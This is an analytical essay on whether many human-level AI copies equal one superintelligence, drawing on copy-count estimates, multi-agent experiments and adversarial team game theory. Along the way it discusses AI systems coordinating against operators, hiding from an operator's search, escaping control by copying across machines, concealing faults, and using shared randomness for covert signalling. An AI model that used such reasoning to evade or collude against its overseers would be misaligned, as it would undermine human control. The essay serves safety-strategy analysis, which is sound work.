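# Is a population of human-level AI systems strategically equivalent to one superintelligence?

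## What does it mean to say that many AI systems equal one superintelligence?

Debates about the risks of advanced AI often centre on a superintelligence, a single system that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. But AI could also become powerful through numbers. A company that had built a system about as capable as a skilled person could run a great many copies at once, faster than any person thinks, and restart them from saved files at will. Some writers hold that such a population would be strategically equivalent to a superintelligence, meaning that an outside party, such as a government or humanity as a whole, could expect the same outcomes from dealing with the population as from dealing with one system with the same total resources. Others think that the population would differ in ways people could exploit. The answer affects which safety methods are worth working on,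 because some methods look feasible against many human-level systems but hopeless against a single, vastly superior one.

### The exchange under "How Smart Are Humans?"

The claim took a sharp form in an online comment thread on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a short post that Joar Skalse, a computer scientist and former member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published on 2 July 2023 and labelled "free speculation". The post questions a common argument that people are far more intelligent than animals, so the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and since nothing suggests that humans are at the top of it, AI should soon surpass them. Skalse doubted that the gap in intelligence between people and animals is so large. Language lets people exchange complex ideas and build up knowledge over generations, which might explain most of the human lead even if a person were only, say, 1.5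 times as intelligent as other primates. If the gain from language can happen only once, AI may have no second gain of that size, and the world would get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

A commenter countered that if the human advantage lies in passing on knowledge, AI should have a much larger one, because it can pass on knowledge far better. Teaching a student to match an unusually accomplished person is notoriously hard, but copying an AI that had reached that level would require no teaching. Merging two minds might be harder than copying one, but it would probably still be easier for AI than for people.

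In a reply, a defender of the post accepted this and added to the list. Even AI systems equivalent to simulated humans could be copied, restarted from a checkpoint (a saved state), and run at higher clock speeds, and they could make credible pre-commitments (promises that others have good reason to believe). The defender saw no plausible scenario in which unchecked AI systems would fail to end up with most of the power on earth, but thought the source of their advantage still mattered because it determines which safety methods have a chance. Scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work they cannot fully check themselves) and boxing (running an AI in a closed environment with few channels to the outside) looked more realistic to the defender if the AI's lead came largely from things other than overwhelming intelligence.

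The answer to this was that the scenario is "still strategically isomorphic" to one of overwhelming intelligence, because the intelligence is in the collective instead of the individual. If the AIs together far outthink any group of people, supervising them is difficult in much the same ways as supervising one very intelligent AI, and the group is no easier to contain than the single AI.

The defender then granted that a large collective of near-human AIs, left to interact freely for a long time relative to their own speed, would presumably be about as hard to understand and control as a godlike mind in a box. The remaining objection was that people need not allow this free interaction and could still get useful work out of the separate systems, which also differ from a single mind in several other ways that bear on control. So the two sides more or less agree about a population that people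 leave alone, but disagree about whether people would have to leave it alone. That depends on facts about AI systems and their operators that the word "isomorphic" does not settle.

Another commenter disputed the distinction between geniuses and gods, arguing that a genius run at 10,000 times normal speed across 10,000 cores, with instant access to the internet, would be a god, because a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. If this means 10,000 geniuses working in parallel, they would do 100 million person-hours of thinking each hour, or about 50,000 working years. That figure measures how much thinking they would do, but not what it could achieve. The commenter usefully challenged anyone who thinks the distinction matters to describe a threat that requires an AI that cannot be broken down, across space and time, into less intelligent AIs.

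The thread also gives a second reason why the source of the advantage matters. An AI can improve itself a great deal on fixed hardware only if its methods are far from optimal at the start. The defender drew a comparison with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Engineers can speed one up in many ways, but its worst-case running time will still grow exponentially with the size of the formula, unless the conjecture that P differs from NP is false. If the human brain's methods are already close to optimal, AI systems will still surpass humans, but mainly through more processors, memory and data, which somebody has to supply and could therefore ration.

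An opponent replied that human researchers are far from the limit, at least at AI research, and gave the example of ReLU, a very simple function now common in neural networks. On this account, a paper in *Nature* explained ReLU's merits in 2000, the field ignored it for about a decade, and the function was dominant by 2015. The opponent argued that an AI would get a huge boost just from trying out the good ideas in old papers. The defender answered that any reasoner with limited computing power has to skim most of what it knows, so even a near-optimal AI would often miss things that look obvious in hindsight. Neither side could show how far human methods are from the optimum. But the ReLU case suggests that some of the available gains require only enough competent readers with enough time, which a population of human-level systems would have.

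### How one AI system becomes many

The advantages on the defender's list come from how computers store and run AI. A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers. During training, a program adjusts these numbers little by little until the model does well at its tasks. The weights contain whatever the model has learned, including its habits and anything that resembles a goal. They are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can make an exact copy of it.

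The file that holds a model's weights does nothing until an operator loads the weights onto processors and gives the model some input. The resulting running process is an instance. One set of weights can support many instances at once, each with its own task, if there are enough processors. Instances that start from the same weights are copies. They begin with the same dispositions but may diverge, because each builds up its own record of what it has read, written and done, and that record shapes what it does next. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers even to the same question. A population is all the instances under discussion, which may run from different weights and pursue different goals.

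In arguments about strategy, a checkpoint is any saved state from which an AI system can restart, including the record of its current task. Engineers mostly use the word for weights saved partway through training. A system restarted from a checkpoint has no memory of anything that happened after the save. An operator who dislikes how a conversation went can therefore restore the checkpoint and try again with a system that doesn't know about the first attempt. People negotiating with other people can't do this. The advantage goes to whoever controls the saved file and the processors, which may be the human side.

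Running speed is how much thinking an AI does in an hour, compared with a person. An instance at a speed of 50 would do 50 hours' worth of human thinking in one hour.

### Three claims in one phrase

In mathematics, two structures are isomorphic if their parts match one to one in a way that preserves every relation under study. A situation with a thousand decision-makers can't literally be isomorphic to a situation with one, because the decision-makers can't be matched one to one. The claim that the two situations are equivalent must therefore be about outcomes, and it combines three separate claims, each of which needs its own test.

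A population of AI systems passes the capability test if it can do what one superintelligence with the same total resources could do. It acts as a single player if its members act as if one decision-maker had chosen all their actions. This depends on what the members want, what they know about each other and whether they can rely on each other. The control test concerns people's control position, which is how far they can direct, restrict or stop the AI systems and how far the systems can resist.

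A thousand AI engineers could match a superintelligence in capability, in acting as one player, or in being hard to stop, without matching it in the other two. In the first case, each is about as good as a competent human engineer, and together they design a power station as well and as quickly as a superintelligence would. But half work for the buyer and half for the builder, with opposed instructions, and the operators can shut down any of them within a minute. In the second case, all thousand share the same goal and coordinate perfectly, so they act as one player. The operators can still shut them down easily, and they are less capable than a superintelligence because their task depends on a single idea too difficult for any of them. In the third case, they are mediocre engineers who quarrel over everything, but they have copied themselves onto so many machines under so many owners that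 nobody can find them all. People could not stop this population any more than they could stop a superintelligence that had escaped in the same way. Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have caused a mild version of this problem for decades.

In practice the three affect one another. A united population will get more done because it wastes less effort, and a more capable one will find more ways around its safeguards. But an argument that establishes one claim does not establish the others, and the thread shows how easily a reader can mistake one for another. The calculation with 10,000 geniuses is about capability, while the remark about boxing a group is about control and assumes that the members would work together against the box.

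### Superintelligence and singleton

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom also allowed for a collective kind, made up of many lesser minds that communicate and coordinate well enough. Here the word has to mean a single system, because otherwise a good enough population would count as a superintelligence by definition.

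A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain. The definition doesn't specify what the agency is made of. A world government with millions of officials would be a singleton if it could settle its internal disputes and enforce the result everywhere, and a population of AI systems could be one under the same conditions.

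A superintelligence need not be a singleton. Two rival states might each build one, or a single superintelligence might exist in a world where people still control its electricity supply and the armed forces. Acting as a single player is also a weaker condition than being a singleton. A large firm often acts as one player in a market without controlling it, and a population of AI systems could likewise act as a single player while being one power among several.

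### The game theory behind the question

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone or anything that makes such a choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that player's own standards. A player doesn't have to be selfish or have feelings to have payoffs, so an AI system whose only aim was to cure malaria would have them too.

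Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have different goals and work for the same operator. Each has cut a corner in its work and knows that the other has too. Each can keep silent or report the other. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 4 by reporting and 3 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. A does better by reporting in both cases, and so does B, so both report and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both to report.

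The operator gains from the dilemma because it learns of both faults. A single system that did both jobs and cared about the sum of the two payoffs would have kept silent about both faults, because that gives a total of 6, rather than 4 or 2. The operator's result therefore depends on whether it faces two players or one, even when the jobs and abilities are the same.

A player's maxmin value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A's worst result is 0 if it keeps silent and 1 if it reports, so its maxmin value is 1. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least as high as the player's maxmin value. No player has reason to accept less, so any lasting agreement must give each player at least that much. If both systems keep silent, each gets 3, which is well above this minimum, but nothing in the game makes them keep silent.

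Players can sometimes raise their guarantee by acting at random. Suppose an AI process hides on one of two servers and the operator has time to search only one. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If the process always hides on the same server, it can guarantee only −1, but if it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it gets 0 on average wherever the operator looks. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to zero. One player can gain only if the other loses, so they have nothing to bargain about.

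Most dealings between people and AI systems would leave room for a bargain. The disagreement point is the payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. Suppose a firm and an AI system can together produce something worth 10, which they divide between profit for the firm and computing time for a project the AI values. Without a deal, the firm falls back on older software, which is worth 4 to it, and the AI gets nothing. The gains from agreement are 6, and a party's bargaining position is the share of those gains it can expect. If they split the gains equally, the firm gets 7 in total and the AI gets 3.

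If a second AI system could do the same work and would accept 2, the firm's fallback in its talks with the first would rise from 4 to 8. That would leave only 2 to share, and an equal split would give the firm 9 and the first AI 1. The firm keeps this advantage only while the two AI systems bargain separately. If they act as one player and refuse together, the firm's fallback is again its old software, worth 4.

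## Can many human-level minds do what one greater mind can do?

Whether a population could pass the capability test depends on which kind of superintelligence it has to match, and Bostrom's book distinguishes three. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that a person is smarter than a chimpanzee. A population of fast copies has speed and numbers, so the question is whether these can make up for a lack of quality.

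Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, because each could do the necessary research. He called this their indirect reach. Their direct reach, meaning what each could do by itself, would differ. Speed suits long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before. A collective suits work that can be split into parts for separate members to do and check, such as building a spacecraft. Bostrom expected the quality form to have the greatest direct reach, since some problems might be too hard for any practical number of lesser minds. For example, Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and a large group of mediocre writers would probably not have produced its equal.

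### How many copies could there be?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, sets aside whether AI systems would want to do this and assumes that they would coordinate. Karnofsky starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computing power used for training can afterward run a great many copies.

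Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. He supposed that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky described the copies as equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion, and more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel. They could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, which might bring their number into the billions.

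Karnofsky concluded from this that a hostile population with human skills and numbers comparable to humanity's would threaten civilisation, even if no member were smarter than a person. If he is right, such a population could be strong enough to win. That is a weaker claim than equivalence, because the population could win without being able to do everything a superintelligence could.

The 300 million is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing that figure alone to the central estimate would leave 30 million copies. A company that had spent nearly everything on training might also have little money left for running copies. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had worked. On the other hand, a copy that runs all year works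 more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, raises a more damaging objection. Developers had begun to get better results by letting a model think for longer about each task, which shifts costs from training the model to running it. If the first human-level AI needs 100 times as much computing per task as expected, its owner can run it on only 1% as many tasks, and 300 million copies become 3 million. Such an AI might even cost more than human labour at first, which would give people time to study it before it spread.

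Later writers have estimated fewer copies, but faster or more capable ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that would run as millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected computing clusters of the necessary size by about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that one leading company will be running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, giving them the combined thinking time of 50 million people.

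In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many workers existing hardware could support. They put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make it equal to between 2.4 and 24 million people. The researchers combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million.

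| Estimate | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | about 300 million for a year | about the same | human-level at remote work |
| Amodei | millions | 10 to 100 times | above Nobel Prize winners in most fields |
| AI 2027 | about 1 million | 50 times | superintelligent |
| Epoch AI | equal to 7 million workers (90% interval: 400,000 to about 300 million) | already included in the count | only the tasks GPT-5 could do |

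The AI systems described by Amodei and AI 2027 are far more capable than people, so their figures are not evidence of what a human-level population could do. Epoch AI counted systems that could not yet do most human jobs. Its result also depends heavily on the method, because dividing the same hardware by the estimated computing power of a brain gives only about 100,000 workers. A rougher count in 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) came to 6.8 million for the whole world, about as many as Epoch AI estimated for a single company. Most of these estimates run into the millions, but they are too imprecise to establish how large a human-level population would be.

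### Work that cannot be split

A large workforce is no help with a task that only one worker can do at a time. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed this out for parallel processors in 1967. Suppose that N workers can share a fraction p of a task equally, while the rest has to happen in sequence. The task then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 90% of the work can be split, 10 workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers 9.2 times and 1,000 workers 9.9 times. The speedup can never reach 10 times, because the remaining 10% of the work has to be done in sequence. A project that would take one worker 100 weeks will take at least 10 weeks, however many workers join.

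Running the systems faster gets around part of this limit. At 50 times human speed, ten weeks of sequential thinking take about a day and a half. But if the ten weeks are spent waiting for a cell culture to grow, faster thinking doesn't shorten them, and Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may hold his geniuses back. A superintelligence would also have to wait for cell cultures, but it might need only two experiments where the population needs twenty, because it would have a better idea of what to look for. Amdahl's formula leaves out this possibility because it treats the sequence of steps as fixed.

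The law also concerns a single task of fixed size. A thousand copies can do a thousand unrelated tasks at once, and much of AI's economic power would come from work of this kind.

On joint projects, however, the formula overestimates what a group can do, because it leaves out the work of communicating. If 1,000 workers all have to keep in touch with one another, there are 499,500 pairs. A hierarchy needs far fewer links, which is one reason that large firms have managers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens were used by AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps using software tools, when they developed a web application. Tokens used per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight, then rose as more were added. This result is about token use under one way of organising the work, so a better organisation might move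 the turning point.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies could also improve on one another's judgement. If many judges estimate the same quantity, their separate slips tend to cancel out, but any mistake they all make will survive. Let v be the variance of each judge's error, a measure of how widely it scatters, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of N judges then has an error variance of v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For M fully independent judges it would be v/M. Setting the two equal gives

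M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If the correlation between copies' errors, r, is 0.2, then 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1,000/200.8 independent judges, or about five. A million copies are also equivalent to about five, because the equivalent number of independent judges, M, cannot exceed 1/r. If each judge is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority of 1,001 independent judges would almost always be right, while a majority of five would be right only 68% of the time. The conversion is exact for averages and only approximate for votes, but the loss of accuracy is about this large.

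Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. On one of those 160, all 37 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers, and on six others, 36 models agreed on a wrong answer. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer.

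Models' errors do not seem to become more independent as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

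These rates of agreement on wrong answers don't translate directly into r. They also come from different models, whereas copies of one model share the same weights and so presumably even more blind spots. Still, random variation between copies has some value, as the results below on repeated sampling from one model show.

Shared errors matter less when answers are easy to check, because one success among many attempts is then enough. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Some tasks come with an easy check. A computer can verify a formal proof, and someone trying a thousand keys can see when one opens the door. A large population therefore has the greatest advantage on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and it helps least when only good judgement can distinguish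 a right answer from a plausible one.

### One agent against several on the same budget

Teams of AI agents often beat a single agent in published tests, but the teams have usually had more computing power. Strategic equivalence compares systems with the same total resources, so the useful experiments are those that give the team and the single agent equal computing power.

The broadest study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, either as a single agent or as a team. In the four team designs, agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined the last two approaches. A lone agent got more rounds of work to make up for the team's extra members.

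The results depended almost entirely on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, which involves making objects in *Minecraft*, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time. Every team did worse, and agents working separately succeeded 17.0% of the time. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed a separate agent, and used its budget on messages. Across all tasks and team designs, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%.

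Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is uncertain, because the effect behind it lost statistical significance when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The models date from 2025 and the largest team had nine members, so the results are not a forecast for millions of copies. But the number of exchanges grew faster than the team, and the researchers extrapolated that ten agents would need about 157 turns where one needs seven.

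Splitting a token budget among copies that all see the same material should, in theory, help little, because a message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the sender had. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used this to predict that one agent with all the material should do at least as well as a team, provided it makes good use of what it has read. They tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving both sides the same number of tokens to think with. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a single agent averaged 29.0% and a debating team 37.0%. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debaters 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it.

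Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from having several tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies. In one of them, a single run of a model averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A plain vote over the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, scored 74.7%, so the debate made the group worse. Across all nine studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below single models that had several samples or an equal budget.

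Smaller experiments have mostly had similar results. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between a three-role team, which scored 76.9%, and one agent, which scored 75.4%, although the team made 1.8 times as many model calls per task. The study used only one small model, so we can conclude less from it. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with proofs of correctness, dividing the work into subgoals clearly helped Google's Gemini 3 but not Claude 4.5 or GPT-5.

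With a fixed budget, several copies beat one mainly when the work can be divided or when one agent can't handle all the material. The experiments leave two large gaps. First, agents now communicate mostly in text, and Kim and colleagues note that models that shared their internal states directly might avoid some of the overhead. A population joined that closely would begin to resemble a single mind. Second, all of these studies compare several instances with one instance of similar ability, but the question here is whether they can match something much smarter.

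### Kasparov against the World

A 1999 chess game matched many people against one stronger player. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the team's moves. They had a day for each move, four young experts to recommend options, and a public forum for analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

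Hardly any of the voters could have seriously challenged Kasparov alone, so the team closed much of the gap, largely through organisation. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, drew together the forum's analysis, and the voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. A vote among thousands of amateurs without this coordination would probably have gone much worse, because amateurs overlook many of the same things.

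It was only one game, and Kasparov could read his opponents' forum. But the comparison also favors the crowd in one way, because Kasparov was human, and the best chess programs now surpass him by more than he surpassed an ordinary grandmaster. The game shows that numbers and time can make up for some lack of quality, but not how much they could do against a far larger gap.

### Would the population stay at human level?

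Someone who believes in the equivalence can accept all these limits and still argue that the population would soon surpass human level by doing AI research. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes recent progress in AI to between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers. If at least as many human-level AI workers joined them, progress should speed up substantially, and each advance would make the AI workers better at producing the next. The estimates above suggest that this condition would be easy to meet, since even 1% of Karnofsky's population would be 3 million researchers. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the process had already started at Anthropic, where AI was writing much of the code, and that one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one or two years.

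Forethought describes how the combined work of many runs could become the ability of a single system. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A search through possible moves used a model's quick evaluations of positions, thousands of them, to choose better moves than the model could alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search, until it could produce in one step much of what had previously taken thousands. Repeating the cycle produced a player far beyond human level. A population of AI systems might similarly train on its own best work, although most research lacks a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

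The earlier limits apply to AI research too. Experiments take time, and they compete with the researchers for computing power. *AI 2027* expects a leading company to use about 35% of its computing power on experiments and only 6% on running its million AI researchers, so adding more researchers would not speed up everything. *Counting AGIs* also considers the possibility that progress might stall for a while near human level. But AI research often produces a measurable score, which suits a population that can try many ideas and keep the few that work. A rapid climb is still possible, but we can't infer its speed from the size of the population.

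Even if the reply is right about the research, it makes the population a route to a superintelligence rather than the equal of one. If the population could already do everything a superintelligence could, it would not need to build one. Bostrom noticed that present-day humanity also equals a superintelligence in indirect reach, if people can eventually create one. Nobody would conclude from this that a government today can expect the same outcomes from dealing with the world's scientists as from dealing with a superintelligence.

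The distinction between a human-level population and a superintelligence matters more in practice the longer the population takes to build one. Until then, its owners can ration the chips it needs for experiments, and its members may themselves hesitate to build a successor that might not share their goals. People would have time to use these differences if the work took ten years, but a government that needs months to respond would hardly notice them if it took three weeks.

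## When does a group with one goal play as a single player?

A population could match a superintelligence in ability and still be a weaker opponent because its members interfere with one another. Equivalence is most likely to hold when all the members have the same goal. Game theorists call players with identical payoffs a team, and they call a zero-sum game between a team and one opponent an adversarial team game. Much of the research on these games builds on *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* by von Stengel and Koller (1997).

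A shared goal doesn't by itself make several players act as one. Suppose two AI systems have to restart a service that will run only if both load the new settings. If both load the old settings, the service stays down. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither system can fix the problem by changing only its own choice, although a better equilibrium exists. A single system in charge of both machines would have loaded the new settings on both. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) proves that a team can end up with nothing in such an equilibrium when it could have guaranteed itself something, even if it has only two members with two options each.

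Von Stengel and Koller studied the best result a team can guarantee when each member chooses its own strategy and randomizes independently. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the strategies achieving this result always form a Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better for the team. The results below assume that the members find the best strategy their means of coordination allow, so any remaining loss comes from what they don't know and can't coordinate.

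### One game under three conditions

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares teams that can communicate throughout a game, teams that can only agree on a plan beforehand, and teams that can do neither. In one example, the opponent chooses between two actions, say left and right. One team member, the observer, sees the choice but can't act on it. Suppose three other members then each choose left or right without seeing what the opponent or the others chose. The team gets 1 if all three match the opponent's choice and 0 otherwise, so the game's value to the team is the chance that all three match when both sides play as well as they can.

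If the team can communicate throughout, the observer tells the others what the opponent chose, and they always win. The value is 1.

If the members can talk only beforehand, the observer has nothing useful to tell them yet. But they can toss a coin and agree that all three will go left on heads and right on tails. They then win half the time, whatever the opponent does. The chance that all three go left and the chance that all three go right can't add up to more than 1, and the opponent can choose whichever direction is less likely, so no plan can do better and the value is 1/2.

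If the members can't even share a coin toss, each has to choose at random independently. With fair coins, all three match the opponent with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Biased coins don't help, because if a member goes left with probability p, then p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The chance that all three go left times the chance that all three go right is the product of three such terms, so it is at most (1/4)³, or 1/64. At least one of the two chances must therefore be 1/8 or less, and the opponent will choose that direction.

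The three versions have the same players, goals and options, and differ only in how the team's members can coordinate. That difference lowers the team's chance of winning from certainty to one in eight.

### Why full communication turns a team into one player

Celli and Gatti proved that a team that communicates freely throughout a zero-sum game against one opponent can be replaced by a single player without changing the value of the game. This player has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets anything it has seen or done.

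The proof uses a hypothetical mediator, which could be a central computer program. Whenever a member has to act, it reports what it knows to the mediator, which recommends an action based on all the reports and recommendations so far. In most games, some players would have reason to lie to the mediator or ignore its advice. Here nobody does, because the recommendations maximise a payoff that all the members share, and a member that misled the mediator could only lower its own payoff.

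Every decision can therefore draw on everything the team has seen and done. Celli and Gatti redraw the game so that the team treats two situations as different whenever its pooled information distinguishes them, even if the member making the decision couldn't tell them apart in the original game. One player can now make all the team's decisions, and that player has perfect recall because the pooled information only grows. The result is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Linear programming, a standard method, solves it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play.

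This theorem is the best support that game theory offers for the equivalence claim. It holds for any number of members, and none of them has to be unusually intelligent. But it compares the team with a single player that has the same options. If a superintelligence could think of a move that no member of the population would ever think of, it and the population would face different games, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

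When all players move once and at the same time, a team that can synchronise its choices is equivalent to a single player whose actions are the possible combinations of its members' actions, as Basilico and colleagues note. The members don't need to communicate during the game because none of them learns anything new to report. Communication becomes valuable when only some members receive new information during play.

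### A team that can only plan ahead

A team that shares a plan but doesn't communicate afterwards also corresponds to a single player with imperfect recall, meaning one that may lose information it once had. More exactly, there are two situations that the player can't tell apart when it has to act, even though it saw or did different things on the way to them. For example, someone who looks at a map, puts it away and can no longer remember whether to turn left has imperfect recall.

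*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the correspondence precise. It leaves the game unchanged but gives all the team's decisions to one imaginary coordinator, who knows at each decision only what the team member making it would know. In the game of left and right, the coordinator sees the opponent's choice when acting as the observer, but has forgotten it by the time it chooses for the other three. The coordinator can still toss a coin before the game to choose a complete plan, just as a team with a shared plan can.

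The correspondence also works in reverse. Any player with imperfect recall, in a two-player zero-sum game, can be turned into a team by giving each of its decisions to a different member. (Carminati and colleagues assume that everyone always knows how many moves have been made, an assumption that matters for copies.)

They also show how to turn the forgetful coordinator into a player that forgets nothing. The new player uses only the information the whole team shares, and it issues instructions for every case instead of choosing an action. Suppose two poker players secretly work together. An imaginary coordinator at the table can't see their cards, but it can tell one of them to raise with an ace and fold with anything else. If that player raises, the coordinator learns they have an ace. The partners don't need a real coordinator, because each can work through the same agreed instructions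 in their head.

Each strategy in the new game matches a strategy in the old one with the same payoffs, and vice versa, so the two games are strategically equivalent. But the new game can be exponentially larger, because the number of possible instructions grows rapidly as the members' information differs more. If the members all have the same information, the original coordinator already has perfect recall. So a team can fall short of an ordinary single player only to the extent that its members know different things.

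A shared secret can also let teammates communicate privately over a public channel. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one teammate sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and publicly announces a bit. A partner and an opponent then each guess the original bit. The team wins 1 if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise. Without a shared coin toss, the opponent can learn as much from the announcement as the partner can, so the team can average at most −1/2. If the teammates have secretly tossed a coin beforehand, the first can announce the true bit after heads and the opposite bit after tails. The partner can then always work out the original bit, while the opponent can only guess, which raises the team's average to 0.

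Without shared randomness, the coordinator is handicapped not only by its bad memory but also by having to make a new, independent random choice for each member. Neither side in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game loses anything by revealing its probabilities in advance, as long as its actual choices remain secret. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that this basic theorem doesn't hold for teams without coordination. If the three members in the game of left and right have to reveal their probabilities first, they can guarantee only a 1/8 chance of winning. If the opponent has to reveal first, its best option is to choose each direction half the time, and the team can then win half the time by having all three members go left.

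| What the members can do | Matching single player | Value in the example | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate throughout | Perfect recall | 1 | Time grows polynomially with the game tree |
| Share a plan made beforehand | Imperfect recall | 1/2 | NP-hard |
| Neither | Imperfect recall and separate random choices | 1/8 | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In tests with a one-hour time limit, Celli and Gatti's program could solve games with more than 16,000 possible endings for communicating teams, but only games with about 2,000 endings for teams with a shared plan.

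### How much can a team lose?

In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially with the size of the team. Basilico and colleagues studied games in which everybody moves once, at the same time, with payoffs from 0 to 1. If a team has k members with m options each, a shared plan can be worth up to m^(k−1) times as much as separate random choices. In the game of left and right, three members act and each has two options, so the limit is 2², or 4, which is the ratio of 1/2 to 1/8. For ten members with two options each, the limit is 512.

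In games with several rounds, Celli and Gatti found that the loss from not communicating has no upper limit as the game tree grows. They constructed games in which a communicating team does better than a team with neither communication nor a shared plan by a factor of half the number of possible endings. With 2,048 endings, that factor is 1,024. Even a team with a shared plan can do worse than a communicating team by a factor of the square root of the number of endings.

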